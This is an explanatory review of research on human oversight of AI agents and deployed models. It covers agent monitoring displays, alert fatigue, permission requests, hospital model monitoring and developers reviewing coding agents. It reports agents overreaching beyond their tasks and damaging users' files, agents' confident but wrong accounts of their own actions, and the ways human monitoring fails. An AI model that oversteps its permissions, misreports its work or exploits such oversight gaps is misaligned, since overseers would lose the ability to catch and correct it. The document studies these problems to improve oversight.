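If people miss errors because they don't look in the right place, a better display might direct them to it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tried this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a tool in which an AI agent uses a web browser while a person watches. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

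The first study used the existing display, which lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

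For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with its own tasks, which may account for some of this difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable even if one step went wrong.

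The third study compared the original display with a new one, which linked the specification to the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the old display and 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from two fewer false alarms.

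Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the old one. But those who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks next to requirements shown as met raised their confidence. The display based these ticks on the agent's own account, so it also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as met.

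Twelve participants are too few to rule out a real improvement in accuracy or a small decline. The confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on 16 websites, each with a different manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, or skip it to show they disagreed with the agent. The researchers did not tell participants the study was about manipulation.

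Compared with people working alone, people overseeing the agent avoided ten of the designs more often, four equally often and two less often. The paper counts the four ties as improvements, for a total of 14. The largest gain was for the pre-ticked boxes, which participants avoided 33% of the time when working alone and 80% with the agent.

This can't all be credited to oversight, because the study compared people working alone with people overseeing an agent. In an earlier test, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs without any supervision. With a human overseer, these were avoided 91% to 100% of the time. Operator had paused to ask the user about the other five, which were avoided 25% to 82% of the time with an overseer. These five were also the hardest for people working alone, who avoided them 20% to 46% of the time. The agent's pauses probably helped, but many people still approved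 the wrong thing when the agent asked them to decide.

Overseers reported noticing fewer manipulations than people working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected or the one tab it opened, a pattern the researchers call attentional tunnelling. The split screen, which showed the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other, made the problem worse. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

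Many participants avoided a trap without recognising it, by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is a sensible habit, but it can also mean stopping an agent that is doing nothing wrong. The study could not measure how often that would happen, because every website contained a manipulation.

### Two reasons why an overseer catches more errors

An overseer who stops everything catches every error. Signal detection theory separates this kind of success from real discernment, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The theory starts from two rates: the hit rate H, the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags. From these it calculates

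sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity measures how different faulty and sound outputs look to the overseer. The criterion measures how much evidence the overseer needs before raising an alarm, so a lower value means more alarms.

Suppose one overseer flags 84% of faulty outputs and 16% of sound ones, while a colleague flags 98% of faulty outputs and 50% of sound ones. The colleague catches more faults only because they flag outputs more readily. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 2, which means they are equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

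Which criterion is best depends on how common faults are and what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule, which, if one counts only the costs of mistakes, is to raise the alarm when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one:

β = (share sound / share faulty) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

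If 1% of outputs are faulty, there are 99 sound outputs for every faulty one, so an overseer should demand strong evidence before flagging one as faulty, unless missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm.

An interface can change which mistakes people make, even when their accuracy stays the same, by shifting their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people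 working alone. Knowing more about the subject improved sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. Word puzzles are very different from monitoring, and each person did only 20.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar shift when the overseers were themselves language models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They caught nearly every error, no matter how long an account of careful checking came with the recommendation. But with longer accounts, the most susceptible model rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced these false alarms. People may react differently, but a real dashboard could also lack such labels. For example, a panel that collects every complaint about price may not show which restaurant each complaint was about.

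Sensitivity is harder to improve, but it can be improved. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for mistakes in a language model's step-by-step reasoning. They identified the exact step with the error 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, versus 66.1% with ordinary text, and they were faster with the graph. Greater suspicion alone is unlikely to explain this, because a suspicious reader still has to pick the right step.

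The graph made the evidence easier to check, whereas the ticks in Magentic-UI repeated the agent's claims. That may be why the graph improved detection and the ticks didn't, though the tasks differed in many other ways. A new layout can help overseers detect information, one of the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list, but if the information isn't on the screen, the layout can only make people more or less suspicious.

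Limited sensitivity to errors matters most when the AI is usually right. In-Mind's research overview, *Human oversight of AI*, gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If a doctor reviewing the tool's answers corrects half of the wrong ones but overturns 6% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points and falls by 5.4, leaving it slightly lower than the tool's alone. In the research that In-Mind summarises, human involvement tends to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions.

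One way around this is to stop asking people to judge the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. With the same 80% and 90%, and independent mistakes, the accuracy is

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 92.8%.

The gain shrinks if people and the AI struggle with the same cases, as they often will. Achieving it also requires a person to work through every case from scratch, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

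### What 585 alerts a day do to an overseer

Most organisations can't have people check everything, so software selects the outputs that people see. Consider a system that produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 1% are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

100 × 0.90 = 90 real alerts

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false alerts

The overseers receive 585 alerts, of which 90 (15%) are real. Ten faults trigger no alert. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts take 49 hours, which is full-time work for six people.

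The organisation could raise the monitor's threshold. With the same sensitivity (d′ is about 2.9), a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of sound outputs would catch about 73 of the 100 faults. It would send 172 alerts, and 42% of them would point to real faults. By the rule for β, the looser setting makes sense if missing a fault is about 58 times as bad as a false alarm, and the stricter one if it is about 8 times as bad.

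The looser setting finds more faults if people check every alert. Suppose six people can do so. They would find 90 faults with the looser setting and 73 with the stricter one. A single overseer who has time for only 100 alerts a day, and takes them in no particular order, would find about 15 with the looser setting and 42 with the stricter one. If the monitor gives each alert a score, the lone overseer could avoid much of this problem by starting with the highest scores.

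Tiredness strengthens the case for fewer alerts, since the 500th of the day is unlikely to get the same attention as the fifth. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) examines this for coding agents that ask a person to approve risky actions. Each request uses up some attention and makes the person more likely to approve automatically, so beyond a certain point, asking more often makes the system less safe.

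The best-known figures on alert fatigue come from medicine. *Project Hermes* (2026), citing earlier studies, reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction warnings and other notifications. A high override rate can be appropriate, since a perfect overseer would dismiss 85% of alerts if only 15% were real. Alert fatigue does harm when people dismiss real alerts because earlier ones were false, and override rates alone can't show how often this happens. The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their accuracy, since nurses in San Diego answered nearly all of COMPOSER's infrequent alerts even though most were probably false.

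People who use AI agents may get hundreds of permission requests in one session. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people each reviewed an agent's actions as it worked, including seven that went beyond what the task required. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching requests, or 40%. Among the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking people at the time, although only 16 people wrote such rules.

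Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful and clicking through familiar permission requests. Some people switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 of the 290, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. The reports suggest that a vague request gives people little reason to read the next one, but they can't show how well requests work overall because they leave out the times when a request prevented damage.

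### When almost nothing goes wrong

Too few faults can be as bad for attention as too many alerts. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people monitoring for rare signals detect fewer as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In a related problem, automation complacency, operators check a system less when it rarely fails. One of 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

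Checking less can be reasonable, because each check of a reliable system is less likely to find anything. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the overseer, now less attentive, catches 20% of errors instead of 60%. The share of outputs with an uncaught error still drops, from 2% to 0.8%. But the overseer now removes only one error per 500 outputs, down from 15. An organisation that still counts on this person as its main safeguard against a rare disaster has much less protection than it thinks.

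A second check can catch errors that the first one misses, provided they don't both miss the same ones. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30%. If their lapses are independent, only 6% of hazards will get past both. A second check helps most with random lapses of attention, and much less with hazards that are hard for anyone to see.

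### Do AI agents make their overseers worse?

In the August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current AI agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". They base this argument on earlier research and report no new experiment.

The argument begins with people who use an agent to get their own work done and must also judge whether each of its steps is safe and correct. The agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than they can read, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or a passed test. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the skill to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in which automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult failures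 but takes away the practice that would prepare them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI systems partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat approval as success, training will favour output that is easy to approve. Such output would tire users less but also give them fewer reasons to think, making their approvals even less informative.

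The paper replies to three alternative views:

- People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to catch up.
- Better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. They partly agree. But explanations can be wrong, or can fix people's opinion too early, and no display can make up for exhausting shifts or a lack of expertise.
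- Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences relies on the same people whose judgement is in doubt.

The short-term part of the argument is well supported. People rely on passed tests and plausible steps, and many approve actions they shouldn't. The long-term part is much less certain, because an hour-long experiment can't show whether skills decline over a year. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so a loss of skill would leave more defects unfixed. But people who frequently delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did, which is not what one would expect if using agents quickly eroded the ability to check them. With 36 participants, who rated their own experience, the study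 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The studies of improved displays are also evidence against the most pessimistic reading. The interactive graph raised detection by 19 percentage points, so the way an AI presents its work can make people better overseers. But Magentic-UI's new display fits Mitchell and colleagues' reply about transparency, because it gave people more help and left them more confident in their mistakes. Anyone who wants to rely on better tools therefore has to test whether people catch more errors with them, not just whether users like them or finish sooner. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike the designs that reduce overreliance.

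### From an hour in the laboratory to months of watching

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in routine use. Four of the six programming tasks began with a defect, half the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, and every website in the manipulation study contained a trap. People are worse at detecting rare signals, so laboratory results probably overstate the share of faults an overseer would catch when only 1% of outputs are faulty. The experiments also did not include long monitoring sessions, which tire people.

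Other differences could make the laboratory results too pessimistic. Participants had little to lose, and one of the programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes". A doctor responsible for a patient may look harder for errors. Someone who has used a system for months may know where it tends to fail, but participants had no time to learn this.

A realistic experiment would take months. At a fault rate of 1%, an overseer would have to review 10,000 outputs to encounter about 100 faults. At five minutes per output, that is more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and the estimate of that person's detection rate would still have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a field study of developers, points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, which is unsurprising given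 how long a realistic experiment would take.

Organisations could collect better evidence themselves, and much sooner, by planting known errors in the AI's output and recording which ones overseers catch, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But planting errors makes them more common, and overseers who know about the practice may watch more closely, so the measured detection rate would probably be somewhat too high.

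*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who caught each error when a person and a team of AI agents ran three X-ray experiments. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These figures cover only errors that someone found and corrected, so the number missed is unknown. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs. The person more often caught problems that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at charts made by one of the agents.

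## Who looks at these dashboards in practice, and what do they do about what they see?

In the experiments, researchers had people look at the dashboards. In a workplace, the organisation has to make checking them part of someone's job, and that person has to keep doing it after the novelty wears off.

### How many organisations monitor their models

The best national figures come from US hospitals, which the American Hospital Association surveys each year about information technology. The chief information officer usually completes the survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, meaning models within the health record system that classify people or give them risk scores. Of these hospitals, 79% had carried out "post-implementation evaluation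 or monitoring" on at least a few models, and 58% on all or most of them.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures less accurately, stating that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after implementation. The number comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the same survey but did not specify how many of its models a hospital had to monitor to be counted. It matches Chang and colleagues' figure for hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, so it leaves out those that monitored only some. Conteh and colleagues also write that most of the monitoring hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, but the survey had no question about drift.

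Even so, 79% may overstate how common ongoing monitoring is. The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated with their own data, and it combined "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" into a single item. A hospital that checked a model once, three months after launch, could give the same answer as one whose staff open a dashboard every morning. The survey did not ask how often staff checked their models or what they did about problems.

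At another 18% of hospitals with predictive AI, the person who was supposed to know most about the hospital's IT answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone was checking the models. Only about 3% reported no monitoring at all. Just 51% of hospitals responded to the survey. The analysts weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, location and similar characteristics, but weighting can't correct the results if hospitals that neglect monitoring were also less likely to respond.

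Monitoring is least common in hospitals that have to manage on their own:

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Of those, monitor all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |

Four in five of these hospitals got at least some of their models from the company that supplies their health record system. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a sudden jump may partly reflect who filled in the survey, but a hospital that doesn't know where a model came from will find it hard to report a fault to the right people.

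Outside healthcare the evidence is thinner. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, recruiting most through social media and the rest through a paid survey site. Of these, 77% said they monitored their systems in production: 47% with automated tools, 19% manually, 9% by relying on user feedback and 2% with a mixture. More experienced practitioners were no more likely to use automation. Several respondents said they checked generative AI by hand because they could not find suitable tools.

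Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results could be right, because one counts people and the other counts models. If every practitioner ran ten models and monitored only the most important one, all of them would report that they monitor models, but only 10% of the models would be monitored.

About three-quarters of the surveyed practitioners who monitored their systems had encountered problems in production, compared with fewer than half of those who didn't. Monitoring probably reveals faults that other teams never notice, but some people may also start monitoring because something has gone wrong. The survey data can't be used to separate the two explanations.

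### Why the work falls to nobody

Nearly every hospital has someone nominally accountable for evaluating its models. Two-thirds of those in the national survey named a committee for predictive models, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one. Chang and colleagues compare this to finance, where best practice is for front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors to form three lines of defence. But when several groups are accountable, each can assume that another is doing the work.

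The interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that this happens. The researchers spoke to 21 people, all but two of them in the United States. Ten were clinical informaticists, who manage the use of data and software in patient care. The others were five legal or ethics experts, three computer scientists and three clinicians. The researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and all were involved in academic research, so they probably knew more about AI than the staff of an average hospital.

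Even in this group, the researchers found no structured, well-resourced maintenance plan. A physician-scientist at a large academic health system said staff put a tool into use, looked at its performance "at some time point down the road" and compared the result with the published figures. A hospital that did this could truthfully report post-implementation evaluation under the national survey's wording.

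Many organisations had dashboards, usually to track drift or to compare performance by race and gender, but they had not agreed on which metrics to use. One informaticist described setting thresholds that allowed for seasonal changes and for people getting more done on Mondays than on Fridays. When a metric crossed its threshold, the team would try retraining the model or building a better one. Study participants who described such procedures also called them "pie in the sky".

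Each profession had a reason to leave monitoring to someone else. A machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should have to make sure a deployment was going well, since they were already expected to understand too many other things. The same person thought hospital IT teams were overwhelmed by old software, and another computer scientist described them as "too busy keeping the lights on". Clinicians use the tools every day, but they see one patient at a time. If a nurse noticed that a tool failed for a kind of patient she rarely treats, and a colleague noticed the same thing months later, each might think it was a one-off.

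A legal expert said that relying on the physician to catch the errors is like sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper. Staff turnover makes oversight harder. One informaticist kept training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them.

The researchers also offer a more critical explanation, which they call strategic ignorance. Courts do not always hold institutions liable for harms they claim not to have known about, so a hospital may benefit from not looking. Nearly all participants knew about drift and bias, so simple unawareness does not explain the neglect. But in the quotations, participants mostly describe haste, a lack of staff and a fear of being "left behind" by competitors, which would lead to the same neglect even if nobody wanted to avoid bad news. Extra staff would help an overstretched hospital,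 but a hospital that prefers not to know would need a stronger reason to look.

### Control Tower: a few minutes every Monday and Thursday

A data science team at the Mayo Clinic kept checking its dashboard. The team monitors Control Tower, a model the clinic introduced in 2018 to predict which inpatients at its two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care. Palliative-care staff use the model's scores to decide whom to review. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes the monitoring platform, which the team built over six months with R Shiny, a package for turning statistical code into interactive web pages. The account ends in July 2023, when the platform had been in use for two years.

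The model used 126 features, such as laboratory values and vital signs, and ran about 80,000 times a day. Four people took turns watching it, each for a month. They checked the platform on Mondays, to catch anything that had gone wrong over the weekend, and on Thursdays, to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took 5 to 10 minutes if there were no problems, or 9 to 17 hours a year for the whole team. The model's developer was not part of the rotation, because their main task was to retrain the model when necessary.

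The platform had five screens:

- The opening screen showed the spread of the model's risk scores for each of the past 14 days, with statistics comparing them to the scores on the training data. It also plotted them on a logarithmic scale, because most scores were close to zero and a shift would otherwise be hard to see.
- A table listed every feature, how far it had moved from the training data and how much it influenced the model. Clicking on a feature opened charts of its recent values.
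- A history of each feature went back to the model's launch, in green if the feature was stable and in red if it had drifted significantly.
- A similar history showed how often each feature's value was missing.
- A line graph showed how many predictions the model had made each day. A day with none would suggest that a data feed or the model itself had broken.

This layout suits a short check. Someone can see on the first screen whether the scores have changed, then sort the table to find which inputs might be responsible. The history screen tests each feature at the 5% level, so a few are likely to turn red by chance. The influence ranking is especially useful here because it shows which red features barely affect the scores and can be checked later.

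None of the screens showed whether the predictions were right. The team had planned to monitor concept drift, which required a separate data pipeline to find out which patients received palliative care. The platform was not finished when the clinical trial of Control Tower began recruiting patients, so the team left some features out, and then other projects took priority. Instead, the team watched the risk scores, which can stay steady while a model becomes less accurate.

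Faust and colleagues describe the scores as mostly consistent, with a statistically significant but "functionally small" rise of 0.005% a day. If this means percentage points, the average score rose by about 3.7 points in two years, which is not obviously small for a model that gives most patients a score near zero. More patients may have needed palliative care, or the model may have begun to overestimate the need. Telling which happened would require the missing outcome data.

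### What went wrong with Control Tower

The team published a sample of 14 errors from August 2019 to May 2023, compiled from emails between the data scientists and IT staff. Thirteen were faults in databases, servers or data feeds. In one case, nobody had told the team that a server was due to restart. In others, an upgrade to the health record system caused errors, or a nightly database update ran late and disrupted the morning's scores. Most such problems went away or were easy to fix within a day.

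The remaining error best shows what the platform could do. The team noticed a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart damage. Patients were still having the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for them that was not in the training data, so the model was not receiving the results. The team linked the new code to the old feature, a fix logged on 30 July 2021. Retraining would have been the wrong response because the model might have learned to treat the missing results as meaningful.

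The log does not show how many of the other faults were found through the platform. If the platform had been running for two years by July 2023, the first few entries predate it. Failed requests and server errors also tend to produce error messages, which IT staff may see without a dashboard, whereas someone had to look at a chart to notice the slow, silent fault.

Two checks a week still leave gaps of three and four days. If a silent fault is equally likely to start at any time and the next check always catches it, the average delay is

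(3/7 × 1.5) + (4/7 × 2) ≈ 1.8 days.

At 80,000 predictions a day, the model would make about 140,000 in that time, many of them repeated scores for the same patients. This may be acceptable for palliative care, where staff review the scores and a day's delay is rarely critical, but it would be far too slow for a sepsis alert. The team planned to add automatic emails for sudden changes so that people could check the platform less often.

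Team members sometimes disagreed about whether a shift needed action. One might dismiss a 5% shift in a feature while another wanted to act immediately. They considered setting a fixed limit for each feature, but found this impractical with so many features. Someone would also still have to judge each case, because a large change may reverse by itself or affect a feature that hardly matters. So whoever was on duty emailed the others about any shift, and they decided together. This probably also helped the next person in the rotation, who would already know about recent problems.

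The team used four colours to tell clinical staff about the state of the tool:

| Colour | Meaning | What clinicians should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Everything is working normally | Nothing |
| Green | The layout has changed slightly | Nothing |
| Yellow | Scores may be less reliable, for example because they are a day old | Use the tool with caution |
| Red | There is a serious error, such as a feature missing completely | Stop using the tool until the team has fixed it |

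These messages matter because repairs can take time. When the clinic furloughed some IT staff during the COVID-19 pandemic, problems that they would normally have fixed the same day took up to a week. The team could see faults as quickly as before but had to wait for others to repair them. A yellow or red message let clinicians protect their patients in the meantime.

Control Tower shows that a small team can keep up monitoring alongside other work, at least when the team built both the model and the dashboard, and the checks are short. However, it is one team's account of its own system, and the model was being tested in a clinical trial for much of the period. A hospital that buys 20 models from a vendor would know less about each model and have less reason to care about it. At 10 to 20 minutes a week per model, checking all 20 would take up to seven hours a week, even if nothing went wrong.

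### How developers oversee software agents

Developers who use AI agents to write code have a more direct reason to look, because they have to work with the resulting code. Their tools show a running log of the agent's actions and often its reasoning. In July and August 2025, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 people who regularly used such agents at work, 12 of them daily, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026.

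These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at the log only skimmed it. The researchers suggest this was because participants split their work into small tasks, which an agent often finished in about a minute, so they could wait and check the result. This explanation becomes less convincing as agents take on longer tasks, where an early mistake can affect hours of later work.

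Participants instead noticed trouble through rough cues, such as a task taking unusually long or a conversation running for too many turns. Correcting an agent after it had gone off course often failed. One developer found it more reliable to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Another warned that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10% of the time but always sounded confident, so reading the log more carefully would not have solved every problem.

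Most of the oversight happened before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, some developers wrote detailed instructions or listed actions the agent must never take, while others kept the default settings. Many also agreed a plan with the agent. Afterwards they reviewed the code, and four shortcuts made this faster:

- They treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One developer looked only at the plan and the result, and did not care what happened in between.
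- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or a diagram for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit".

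The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some of them seem reasonable. One participant let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations, while another approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Matching the effort to the risk is good practice. Relying on tests is also efficient, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the defects that the supplied tests did not cover.

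The fourth shortcut is harder to defend, because people who take it check least where they know least. One developer tried to compensate by giving the same task to two agents and trusting the answers they agreed on. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

Reviewing the code was also tiring. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When they asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. This gives people a reason to accept a small flaw rather than ask for a correction.

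Twelve of the participants worked at the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users and expect less experienced people to struggle more. They asked participants what they did but did not watch them work or count errors, so the study can't show how many faults participants missed by taking the shortcuts.

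### When does looking lead to a correction?

There is far less evidence on what people do about what they see than on whether they look. The national hospital survey did not cover this. In the responsibility-vacuum interviews, most participants could describe a model that had failed, but in nearly every case people had discovered the failure by chance or through an informal check. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. That system was apparently ordinary software, but any model using its results would have been wrong too.

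The survey of 91 practitioners provides the only broad figures on repair times. When asked how long they took to identify and fix a problem, 16% said less than a day, 44% said one or two days, and about 40% said three days or more, including 12% who said more than a week. These are self-reported estimates and cover only problems that someone noticed. If respondents counted from when they first saw a fault, a delay like the laboratory's six months of wrong results would not be included.

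Practitioners named retraining as a common response to drift and falling accuracy, and adding computing capacity as a response to slow systems. Naveed and colleagues did not ask how often these measures worked or how many alerts led to any action. Some participants did complain of false alarms and of dashboards that were hard to keep useful "without being overwhelming".

Published cases are scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites six studies that connect monitoring to some form of correction. Several concern whether to retrain or recalibrate a model, including one in which feedback from monitoring helped to avoid a harmful retraining. In two others, one team changed the rules for routing cases and replaced a model, and another arranged second readings and looked for the root cause. Practitioners in Leest and colleagues' focus groups also described faults they had traced and fixed.

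Such cases can show that looking at a dashboard sometimes leads to a repair, but not how often. To estimate that, a team would have to record when each fault began, who or what first revealed it, what people did about it and whether the fix worked. Control Tower's log gives dates and causes but usually not how each fault was found. Even for the troponin fault, Faust and colleagues do not report how long the results had been missing or how many patients' scores were affected. A team could recover much of this afterwards by rerunning the model with the missing results restored and counting the patients whose scores would have led to a review.

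## Why do users export the raw data and work outside the dashboard?

None of Control Tower's five screens could show how many patients the missing troponin results had affected. People with questions like this usually turn to a spreadsheet or a notebook (a document where they write code and see the resulting tables and charts as they go). The most detailed evidence on why they do this comes from business dashboards, which show figures such as sales and web traffic.

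### Twenty people and the dashboards they used at work

Tory, Bartram and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Their Data Voice*, interviewed 20 people from 18 organisations in hour-long video calls. Thirteen were dashboard users, who relied on dashboards made by others and did not see analysis as a main part of their job. The other seven were analysts, who built dashboards or helped colleagues use data, and the researchers asked them what their users struggled with. Each participant showed or described one or two dashboards from work and explained how people used them. The answers therefore concern real tasks, although the researchers did not observe participants during an ordinary working day.

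The researchers looked for breakdowns, moments when a dashboard user could not easily finish a task in the tool they were using. When this happened, people asked someone else to do the task, found a manual workaround, gave up or switched tools. By far the most common switch was the "data dump", in which people extracted data from a dashboard and analysed it in a spreadsheet.

Exporting data was so common that several participants described dashboards that existed only for that purpose. Maria, an IT project manager (all names are pseudonyms), had used the dashboard software Tableau to make what she called "really ugly" reports because her users could not get the data they wanted any other way. They were used to large Excel tables and liked the result, but she considered it an abuse of the software. Two of the four researchers worked for Tableau's maker, though these findings are not favorable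 to the product.

### What they could not do on the screen

Six kinds of task cover most of the reasons for leaving a dashboard:

| Task | People who mentioned it | People who described a breakdown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, sort or regroup the data | 17 | 15 | A consultant's clients wanted to see jewellery sales by brand instead of by type |
| Write an explanation | 14 | 11 | A marketing executive had to explain why the numbers had come out as they did |
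| Add other data | 13 | 12 | An art seller combined card sales from a dashboard with cash sales she had recorded by hand |
| Define new measures or categories | 10 | 9 | A campaign manager calculated the lift from a campaign, which her dashboard did not show |
| See hidden fields | 6 | 6 | A procurement analyst downloaded the data behind a dashboard because the charts showed only some of the fields |
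| Model what might happen | 4 | 4 | A gym manager forecast his income from membership fees |

These are counts of people who raised a problem in an open conversation, so they don't show how often each problem occurs. They also include people who coped without exporting anything, such as the campaign manager, who used a calculator.

Dustin, a gym manager, could see current and past membership on his dashboard but had nowhere to enter an assumption about the future. He expected membership to drop over the holidays, so he copied the figures into Excel and made his forecast with a simple formula that lowered membership by 3% in July and another 2% in August. *What-if Analysis for Business Professionals* (2022), summarising earlier research, describes the same limit among business users more generally.

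Some people left the dashboard after finishing their analysis. Miguel, a recruitment director, sent colleagues a Word or PowerPoint summary before a weekly meeting, with screenshots of the dashboard and written commentary. Better filters would not have saved him this work, because he felt that his colleagues wanted a story about where the company stood and where it was heading.

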